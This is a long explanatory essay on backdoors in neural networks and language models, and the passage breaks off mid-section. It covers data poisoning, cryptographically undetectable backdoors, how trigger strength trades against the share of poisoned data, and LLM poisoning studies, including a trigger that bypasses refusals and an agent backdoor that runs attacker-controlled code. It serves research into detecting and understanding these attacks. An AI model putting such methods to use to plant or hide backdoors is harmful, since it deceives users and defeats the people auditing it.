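# The limits of hiding a backdoor in a neural network

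## What a backdoor is and what counts as hiding it

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that changes the network's output whenever the input contains a feature chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. On inputs without the trigger, the network behaves normally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program answers well on a collection of examples. Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights is very hard, so people who buy or download a network usually test it on their own examples, and a network with a well-made backdoor will pass.

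Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, began this line of research by asking what a dishonest supplier could do to a customer who outsources training or downloads a trained network. They trained a network to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, using a set of 8,612 photographs. To the training images they added copies of stop signs with a yellow square at the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled those copies as speed limits. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

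The averages make the attack look slightly better hidden than it was. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. A customer could have noticed this only by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, which customers who outsource training usually don't have.

Language models, which continue a text one fragment at a time, can also carry backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that write normally until a trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The trigger was the word "SUDO", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the work, describes such backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes. The same team also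 trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request, which is closer to what a real attacker might want.

### The quantities

In the stop-sign case, the attacker wants one particular answer, "speed limit", which is the target output. An attacker can also accept any wrong answer. Gu and colleagues built a network with this kind of backdoor too, and it classified only 1.3% of triggered images correctly.

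Behind the trigger stands a trigger condition, a function V that takes any input x and returns 1 if the input should activate the backdoor and 0 if it should not. For the yellow square the function is simple. It can also be a grammatical pattern or a style of writing, which an endless supply of different inputs would satisfy, and blocking those inputs one at a time then achieves nothing. Writing M(x) for the model's output and r for the target output, the attack success rate is

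Pr[ M(x) = r | V(x) = 1 ],

the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The number means little alone. As Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out, a model that gives the target output to everything has a perfect attack success rate and no backdoor worth the name.

The second measure is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. When a language model's task has no single right answer, researchers adapt this measure. For a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, Souly and colleagues measured how often the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent. They also tested strings that resemble the trigger, to see how precisely the model had learned it.

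The poison fraction is the share of the training examples that the attacker controls, and it depends heavily on the unit counted. Gu and colleagues found that their attack on handwritten digit recognition worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. Souly and colleagues report 0.00016% for their largest model, but they count tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Their 250 poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens in a training set of about 260 billion.

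### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot choose their labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses malware detection as an example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then labels it. These "clean-label" attacks typically need more poisoned examples. An attacker who also controls the labels can carry out the attack used in the stop-sign experiment.

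A more powerful attacker controls the random numbers used in training. Most networks start from random weights, and NIST lists the random number generator among the pieces of source code that an attacker might modify. The customer's data and training algorithm can stay exactly as specified. An attacker who edits the trained model's weights directly is more powerful still, and the most powerful attacker chooses the architecture, or the whole function that the model computes. This attacker could add a second component that looks for the trigger and overrides the answer. Gu and colleagues described this design as the ideal but ruled it out because the customer dictates the architecture in their setting, so they had to produce the same behaviour without changing the architecture.

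The ranking is rough, because a higher rung does not always include the ones below it. Someone who tampers with the random numbers, for example, may never have touched a training example. Kaneko also lists channels that the ranking leaves out: training inputs optimised against the trigger condition, a secret that arrives with the input when the model is in use, and an outside service that the model queries. Whichever route the backdoor takes into the model, it is useless to the attacker unless somebody can later get the trigger into an input.

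### What the defender has

A defender may hold the training data and can then search it for suspicious examples. With black-box access the defender can only submit inputs and read outputs, as the customer of an online service does. White-box access means the full architecture and all the weights. (NIST uses these two terms for what an attacker knows. In the literature on undetectable backdoors they describe the defender.)

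Two other resources matter as much and are harder to get. One is the model as it was before the attacker changed it, which lets the defender look for inputs on which the two versions give different outputs. The other is a set of triggered inputs. Kaneko notes that in practice these come from red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, or from investigations after an incident, and that white-box access alone does not provide them.

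Gu and colleagues compared a backdoored traffic-sign network's average activity on clean and triggered images, and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A customer with the same weights but no triggered images could not have made that comparison.

### Kinds of hiding

In papers on backdoors, the words "stealthy" and "undetectable" cover several different properties. Often they mean that an attack got past the detectors that existed at the time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), who gave the first proof of undetectability in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, complain that this loose usage leads to a cat-and-mouse game between attacks and detectors.

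| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Inconspicuous trigger | A person who looks at a triggered input notices nothing odd |
| Poisoned data that passes filters | Screening the training set does not pick out the attacker's examples |
| Undetectable | No test tells a backdoored model from an honest one much better than chance |
| Unelicitable | The defender cannot make the backdoor fire, even with white-box access |
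| Non-replicable | Seeing triggered inputs does not let anyone make new ones |
| Resistant to reconstruction | The defender cannot recover the trigger condition well enough to sort new inputs into triggered and not |
| Persistent | The backdoor still works after attempts to remove it |

A trigger's visibility is a poor guide to how visible the backdoor is inside the model. A yellow Post-it on a stop sign is easy to see, but the network still passed its validation test because the validation images contained no Post-its. In the digit experiment, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in a corner, which is easy to overlook, but the network's first layer had developed filters that were visibly dedicated to detecting it.

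Clean-looking data doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. An attacker who tampers with the random numbers or the weights leaves the data untouched, so every filter will pass it. Conversely, any reader would find the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues strange, but they go unnoticed because the collection is too large for anyone to read.

Two constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues most sharply separate the different senses of hiding a backdoor. One of them adds to a model a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find an input that fires the backdoor, even given all the weights, and seeing old triggered inputs doesn't help in making new ones. The signature check is not disguised, however, so a defender who opens the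 model may well see it and can then use the public key to tell whether any given input is triggered. That defender has detected the backdoor and reconstructed its trigger condition, but still cannot set it off.

The paper's other construction has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to build a simple kind of network. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even given the weights and training data, provided a certain cryptographic problem is hard. But the attacker adds the same secret quantity to every input to trigger the backdoor, so an observer who has seen one triggered input can trigger any other.

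Some of these properties depend on others. Suppose that models without a backdoor never react to a small change of input the way a backdoored model reacts to its trigger. Then any efficient method of activating the backdoor can also detect it, since the method succeeds only on a backdoored model. In that case, undetectability rules out elicitation by anyone who starts from the model alone. This guarantee no longer holds once a triggered input has leaked, because the definition of undetectability assumes the defender has none.

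Whether a backdoor can be removed is a separate question from whether it can be detected. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the undetectability proof, compares cleaning a model without examining it to using hand sanitizer, which people can do without knowing that their hands are dirty. So it may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Detectable backdoors may also survive retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way. The backdoor had weakened but was still present, and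 the telltale neurons still responded to the trigger.

### Telling two kinds of model apart

"Much better than chance" needs a definition. Training uses random numbers, so the same data and procedure give a somewhat different model on each run. Let H be the probability distribution over models that honest training produces, and B the distribution that the attacker's procedure produces. The total variation distance between them is

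TV(H, B) = max over A of | B(A) − H(A) |,

where A ranges over all sets of models. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Any test for backdoors comes down to a set A of models that the defender flags. If the model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the defender is right with probability

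½ · B(A) + ½ · (1 − H(A)) = ½ + ½ · (B(A) − H(A)) ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(H, B).

At a distance of 0.1, the best possible test is therefore right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. More computing power does not help, because the bound applies to every possible test. The best test flags a model exactly when B is more likely than H to produce it.

Even at 55%, the attacker can face considerable risk. For example, the distance is 0.1 if a procedure leaves an unmistakable mark on one model in ten and no trace on the other nine. An attacker who plants a single backdoor might accept those odds, but one who ships a hundred such models probably would not, because small differences generally add up over repeated independent draws. The calculation also assumes that the defender cannot predict the result of honest training. If the defender could rerun it and get identical weights, H would consist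 of one model, and any alteration would make the distance 1.

Computational indistinguishability asks for less. It considers only efficient tests, those whose running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter n, roughly the size of the cryptographic problem that protects the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues require that for every such test T

| Pr[T flags a model from B] − Pr[T flags a model from H] | ≤ n^(−ω(1)),

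which means that the gap shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. A small enough total variation distance guarantees this, but the converse fails. Two distributions can lie far apart while every efficient test misses the difference. The guarantee is conditional on nobody finding a fast method for the underlying problem, and it describes what happens as n grows, so it does not directly give a percentage for a particular model the way total variation distance does.

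The central question is which kinds of hiding each kind of attacker control makes possible, and what the attacker must accept in return. This may be a lower attack success rate, a larger poison fraction or lost clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues lost clean accuracy when they tried to strengthen their backdoor's effect after the Swedish retraining. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 made the backdoor stronger, lowering accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. In Kaneko's classification of earlier work, the attacks that use poisoned data are claimed to evade detectors or to persist, while those claimed to have cryptographic protection all give the attacker control of the random numbers, the weights or the function itself.

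## How trigger strength trades against the share of poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison the training data chooses how many examples to alter and how strongly to mark them. Altering more examples makes the poisoning easier to find in the data, and a stronger trigger is easier to see in an input. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out how an attacker can make up for fewer altered examples with a stronger trigger, or the reverse, in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

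### The model

The inputs are lists of d numbers and fall into two equally common classes. Each class forms a Gaussian cloud, with points scattered around a centre according to the bell curve. The centres are μ and −μ, and both clouds share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points scatter in each direction. The attacker picks a direction v of length 1 and a trigger strength α, then adds αv to a fraction π of the inputs in one class (the source class) and relabels them as the other (the target class). Because the classes are equally common, the poison fraction of the whole training set is π/2. After training, the attacker adds the same αv to a source-class input, and the attack succeeds if the model assigns that input to the target class.

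Two quantities express sizes in units of the scatter:

S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) and T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

S is the signal strength, the distance from the midpoint to each class centre. The best honest classifier has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. T is the size of a trigger of strength 1, so a trigger of strength α moves an input by A = αT noise units. The main results assume that the trigger is perpendicular to the signal once the scatter has been made equal in all directions. Otherwise an honest classifier would already react to the trigger, which could push inputs towards the target class without a backdoor.

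The learner is a single artificial neuron that computes

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

and picks a class by the sign of the result. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label, +1 or −1. The squared term is the only feature the neuron can learn, and it measures how far an input lies along the direction u, on either side.

With fixed features, β is zero and the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. This represents "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features hardly change and only their final weighting does. With learned features, Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that overlaps most with the trigger. A random direction would be nearly useless because it typically has only 1/√d of the maximum overlap, or about 3% in a thousand dimensions.

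Setting u by hand assumes that training finds the trigger. Seddik and Seddik checked this by training u along with everything else at π = 0.1. The learned direction reached 95% of the maximum overlap for a trigger of 4 noise units and 64% for one of 16. The learned-feature result holds once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 32% at π = 0.01 and 10% at π = 0.0001. But the check used a large poisoned share and unlimited data, so it doesn't show whether training would find the direction from one poisoned example in ten thousand.

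### The budget curve

The budget curve gives the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen attack success rate a at each value of π. For small π it is

α = (1/T) · [2k / ((1 − k)π)]^(1/2) with fixed features,

α = (1/T) · [4k / ((1 − k)π)]^(1/4) with learned features,

where k = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a)) / (1 + 2S²). An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong against learned ones.

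The exponents arise because trigger strength A counts twice, once during training and once when the attacker uses the backdoor. With fixed features, training tilts the weights along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πA, since the pull grows with both the share of poisoned points and their distance in that direction. A triggered input lies A units along the same direction, so its output shifts in proportion to πA × A = πA². With learned features, the neuron responds to the square of the displacement, which is about A² on a poisoned point. Training gives this squared feature a coefficient proportional to πA², which would be zero without the poison. A triggered input multiplies that coefficient by A² again, so the shift is proportional to πA⁴. Keeping the shift constant as π falls requires A to grow as π^(−1/4).

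Take S = 1.5, T = 1 and a target success rate of 90%. An honest classifier has 93.3% accuracy and misclassifies 6.7% of triggered inputs by accident. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, k = 1.5 × 2.78 / 5.5 ≈ 0.76, and the trigger strengths in noise units are:

| Poisoned share of the source class | Fixed features | Learned features, small-π formula | Learned features, exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
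| π = 0.01 | 25 | 6 | 7.7 |
| π = 0.0001 | 251 | 19 | 19.4 |

The last column differs because the formula for learned features holds in the limit as π approaches 0. At π = 0.01, a trigger of 6 noise units succeeds about 80% of the time, because the squared feature also amplifies the random scatter of the triggered inputs. The correction is nearly zero at π = 0.0001.

An auditor who assumes fixed features would therefore overestimate the necessary trigger size by a factor of 3 to 4 in the first row and about 13 in the second. These triggers are still large compared with the distance between the two class centres, which is only 3 noise units. A trigger of 6 units moves an input by twice that distance, and one of 251 units moves it by more than eighty times that distance.

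No trigger strength brings the success rate to 100%. As π goes to zero, both kinds of learner approach the same ceiling,

Φ((1 + S²)/S),

which is about 98.5% in the example. The clean classes force the neuron to keep some weight on the ordinary signal, and random scatter along that signal carries the remaining 1.5% of triggered inputs back to their true class. The ceiling hardly protects anyone, because (1 + S²)/S is never less than 2 and the ceiling is therefore never below 97.7%.

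### What the poison does to clean accuracy

In this model, clean accuracy equals Φ(S) plus a correction of order π². At π = 0.01, the correction is on the order of one part in ten thousand, too small for any ordinary test to find. Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves no first-order signature for a defender to detect.

Their proof supports this only for accuracy averaged over the two classes. Accuracy on the source class falls by an amount proportional to π, and accuracy on the target class rises by the same amount, so the average stays the same. In the example with π = 0.01, each change is about 0.28 of a percentage point. The traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues showed a larger shift of the same kind between speed-limit and warning signs. Finding such a shift would not prove that a network has a backdoor, because the shift does not depend on the trigger's strength and accidentally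 mislabelling the same number of examples would also produce it.

### The image experiments

Seddik and Seddik tested the theory on pairs of classes from three standard image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and small colour photographs of ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For the budget curves, they estimated the mean and covariance of each pair, drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with those values, and searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 and −1/2 on every data set.

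This confirms that the formulas hold for a finite sample. It is weak evidence about real images, because the curves came from points generated as Gaussian. The poisoned share also ranged from 1% to 36% of the source class, so the figures for 0.01% are extrapolated. Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network with and without feature learning, which gives better evidence that the effect extends beyond one neuron. With feature learning, a weaker trigger was enough at every poisoned share, though they report no exponent for the network.

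They also list attack success rates at fixed trigger strengths. With 1% of the source class poisoned, the rates for fixed and learned features were:

| Data | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15% / 97% | 28% / 99% | 59% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7% / 95% | 10% / 99% | 25% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% / 53% | 28% / 97% | 42% / 99% |

With 5% poisoned and α = 5, the gap nearly closes, and fixed features give 97% or more on all three.

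Two results do not fit the theory. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 97% with learned features and 85% with fixed ones at every poisoned share listed, but the theory predicts the same clean accuracy for both learners. The reported attack success of 100% also exceeds the theory's limit of about 99.2% for a learner with 97% clean accuracy. The two learners evidently differed in more than their response to the poison, so we cannot attribute the whole gap in attack success to the trigger detector.

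### Which directions are cheap

In both budget formulas, the required strength is proportional to 1/T. If the trigger lies along a principal direction of the scatter, where the clean data have standard deviation s, then T = 1/s. A trigger of 25 noise units therefore has a strength of 25s, so the required strength is smallest along the direction in which the clean data vary least.

Seddik and Seddik write that T is large when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary, and that a weaker trigger suffices in high-variance directions. Their own definition of T implies the opposite. In the image experiments, they placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance to imitate a stealthy attacker. By the formula, that direction requires the strongest trigger. The exponents are unaffected, but the trigger strengths they measured for the budget curves are higher than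 an attacker free to choose the direction would need.

Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had already reached the low-variance answer by another route. They do not fix a learner. Each training example has a probability q of receiving the trigger, a vector η added to the input, and with it the target label, whatever its true class. So q is the poison fraction of the whole training set. When error is the absolute difference between the predicted and the true probability of a label, their upper bounds become

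error on clean inputs ≤ (R + h) / (1 − q),

error on triggered inputs ≤ (R + h) / q.

Here R is the model's average error on the poisoned mixture that it learned from. The other term, h, is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger (taking the class for which this is larger). The bounds require a longer trigger if it points along the line between the class means. The matching lower bounds are

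error on clean inputs ≥ C₁·q·g − C₂·R,

error on triggered inputs ≥ C₁·(1 − q)·g − C₂·R,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the clean data, and g is the lowest density of clean inputs from the non-target class near a point one trigger-length from their mean.

With enough data, R usually becomes small, leaving only the overlap between triggered and clean inputs. If the trigger moves inputs into a region where clean data are rare, a flexible learner can label the two groups differently without confusing them. For Gaussian clusters, the best trigger direction is therefore the one with the smallest variance.

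Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the number n of training examples grows, the errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as an honest model's error. For Gaussian data and a fixed q, the squared length of the trigger must then be at least of order ln n. The logarithm appears because an honest model's error falls as a power of n, and the Gaussian tail, which falls exponentially in the squared length of the trigger, must shrink at least as fast.

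If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length above zero along that direction succeeds. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for triggers that people cannot see. Seddik and Seddik's formula gives the same result, since α shrinks to zero along with s. For example, the corners of handwritten-digit images are black, so the single bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used lies in a direction where the clean data do not vary. For a language model, a word that never occurs in ordinary text is a similar kind of trigger. When Wang and colleagues used "Brunson" as the trigger in a translation model, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time and a standard score of translation quality fell by 0.3%.

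"Any length above zero" depends on an assumption, namely that the learner masters the poisoned data at the same rate as clean data. A very short trigger makes this hard, because the learner has to give opposite labels to nearly identical inputs. Wang and colleagues' own experiment shows the difficulty. They put a 2-by-2 patch in the corner of MNIST images and a 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 5% of the data, and varied the brightness of the patch on a scale from 0 to 255:

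| Patch brightness | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

A trigger with a brightness of 1 is invisible to a person, and on MNIST it lies in a direction in which the images barely vary, but the attack was unreliable and greatly reduced accuracy on clean data. A brightness of 10 is still faint and worked well on MNIST. So the theory explains why faint triggers can work, but a trigger still needs a minimum strength to work on real networks.

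In their simulation, they drew 100 points from two-dimensional Gaussian clouds and poisoned 20% of them. Error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the class means. That was also the direction of smallest variance, so we can't tell from this simulation which of the two properties made the direction best.

### When the training trigger and the test trigger differ

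At a 5% poison fraction, faint patches reduce clean accuracy far more than Seddik and Seddik's theory allows. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trace a similar effect to limited data. They studied linear models in which the numbers of input dimensions and training examples grow together, and found a noise term proportional to their ratio. Because of this term, clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. Analyses that assume unlimited data, such as Seddik and Seddik's, don't include this term.

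Flynn and colleagues also let the trigger strength differ between training and test. An attacker may be limited to a small sticker on a real stop sign but can put any mark on the copies in the training data. With the test trigger held fixed, attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks, and then declines. Very strongly marked examples lie so far from the rest that the model can fit them with a small weight on the trigger direction, and a small weight has little effect when the test trigger is modest. Seddik and Seddik's equations show the same effect. With fixed features, the weight on the trigger direction is largest when the training trigger's strength is about √(2/π) noise units, or 14 at π = 0.01, and shrinks as the strength increases further.

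For squared error, Flynn and colleagues proved that a trigger does the most damage when it lies along the direction of smallest variance. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. The results, averaged over 25 runs, showed the rise in clean accuracy, the peak in attack success and the advantage of low-variance directions.

### Whether the curve explains a constant number of poisoned documents

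Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Seddik and Seddik describe their fourth-root law as the theoretical counterpart of that finding and a possible mechanism for it.

Under the law, a trigger of fixed strength requires a fixed share of poisoned data, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the training set. In the worked example, with the trigger held at 6 noise units, lowering π from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the success rate from about 80% to about 8%, barely above the 6.7% that occurs with no poison. If the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the clean data grow ten-thousandfold, the attacker must make the trigger ten times as strong with learned features, compared with a hundred times for fixed features. In the language-model experiments, however,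 the trigger stayed the same as the data grew.

The model also could not have explained a constant count of poisoned examples, because it includes only their share of the data, π. Seddik and Seddik minimise the average error over an infinite population, so two training sets with the same share are identical in their equations, even if one has ten poisoned examples and the other has ten million.

Wang and colleagues' bounds depend on the number of examples, n, and are easier to reconcile with the finding. If clean text never uses the trigger word, h is zero and the error on triggered inputs is at most R/q. If R also falls in proportion to 1/n, a large enough fixed number of poisoned examples suffices, because q falls at the same rate and R/q stays constant. But that rate is fast compared with the rates of about n^(−2/(p+2)) that Wang and colleagues mention for flexible methods with p input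 dimensions. At those slower rates, the bound would require more poisoned examples as n grows. They leave the case of a vanishing poison fraction open and conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

Language models are also very different from a single neuron trained on Gaussian clouds, and it is not obvious what α would mean for a word. Seddik and Seddik define the trigger as one vector added to every input, as do Wang and colleagues. A grammatical pattern or a style of writing changes each input differently, so neither the budget curve nor the bounds apply to such triggers.

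## How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers who poisoned language models used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption the attacker needs more poisoned documents as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

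### Models trained from scratch

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Because model size and data size grow together under this rule, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three random seeds per combination, this came to 72 models.

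The backdoor made the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by adding the trigger to 300 test passages and recording the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 means the text is visibly broken. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. They tested no numbers between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere in that range.

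| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the first row's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

An attacker who really needed 0.1% of the largest training set would have to place about 155,000 documents of the same length.

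Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned examples. The runs with half and double the data indicate that dilution alone matters little, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes and models with up to 2 billion parameters.

A wider test used the backdoor that switches from English to German. The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate versions. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, attack success again followed the number of poisoned examples. They also took versions from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost at the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. All three reached high attack success after four batches, regardless of how much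 clean text they had already processed.

Four batches hold about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore be nearly independent of the amount of clean data and still differ greatly from one backdoor to another. Packing the poison so densely probably explains part of the difference. Attacks with a higher share of poison in each batch needed more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

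The language-switching backdoor did not reduce clean accuracy, but at first the model also switched languages in response to some strings that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly stopped these mistakes but weakened the backdoor only slowly. An attacker whose documents come early in training therefore gets a more precise backdoor, which is harder to discover by accident.

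### Fine-tuning

After a language model's main training, developers usually fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of poisoned examples needed again changed little as the data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% attack success at every data size. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors planted in fine-tuning, likewise describes tens of poisoned examples as typical of earlier attacks.

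The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, though Souly and colleagues' fitted curve for GPT-3.5 Turbo does rise slightly. By that curve, increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. They caution that other curves would fit the same measurements. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

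Souly and colleagues do not settle whether a backdoor planted in the main training survives realistic fine-tuning. In a small test, they almost eliminated the German backdoor by training Pythia to answer German questions in English, which suggests that such backdoors may not survive. They also do not settle whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned examples.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

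Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. They poisoned only the main training data and used clean data in all later stages. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program the attacker controls. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name.

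Hu and colleagues ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the attack success rates after all stages of training were:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These figures are for poisoned documents that state the rule in ordinary prose. Documents that imitate a conversation with an agent did much worse, scoring 3.2% and 0% in the largest model. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on how they are written.

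In this corpus, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller shares of poisoned documents in the 4-billion-parameter model, with the rare string as the trigger. In the run they used for comparison, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time at 0.1%. The success rate was 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They used about 1,000 test prompts, so the last two rates represent roughly 8 and 14 prompts, each from a single training run. The higher rate at the smaller share is probably noise, but the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

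Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed, in a corpus less than half the size of the largest in that study, and their backdoor barely worked. The comparison is rough, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before any fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger at low shares of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues also kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens. It remains unknown whether the number of documents needed stays constant for this kind of behaviour, and neither team tested models larger than 13 billion parameters.

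### What the best possible learner could withstand

All these numbers depend on particular training methods. Learning theorists ask how much poison would defeat even the best possible learner, and the answer depends on how flexible the available classifiers are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible combination. Straight lines that divide a plane have d = 3, because they can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen.

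Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows which input the learner will face and wants the learner to get it wrong. The attacker may replace a fraction η of the training examples with any others. If some classifier in the class is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order d × η, where d is the VC dimension of the class. One learner achieves this on all data, and for any class with at least three classifiers, no learner can do better on some data.

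A small example shows where the product dη comes from. Suppose the classifiers differ only on 20 rare inputs and can label those in any combination, so d = 20. Each rare input makes up 0.05% of the data and appears about five times in a training set of 10,000, which is enough for a learner to get nearly everything right when the data is clean. An attacker who can change 10 examples (η = 0.1%) can replace every copy of the rare input that is about to be tested. The learner then has to guess its label and is wrong half the time. Rare inputs make up 1% of all tests, so the error is about 0.5%. The product dη is 2%, about four times the error, but the theorem does not specify constant factors like this.

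Poisoning can add much more error when no classifier in the class is always right. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that the best possible learner, which must use randomness, then has an additional error of order √(dη). The 2% would then become about 14%, again ignoring constant factors.

The theorem is compatible with the language-model experiments. As the training set grows, a fixed number of poisoned examples becomes a smaller share of it, so η and the best learner's error should both approach zero. But ordinary training may do much worse than the best learner. The theorem also assumes that the test input comes from the same source as the clean data, and an input with a trigger does not. Hanneke and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem because the attacker changes the test input as well as the training data.

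### Backdoors need spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) analyses attacks that use triggers. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger that leaves their true label unchanged, and labels them as the other class. The learner then picks any classifier that fits the whole training set without error. The backdoor can work only if some classifier is right on all ordinary inputs and wrong on triggered ones.

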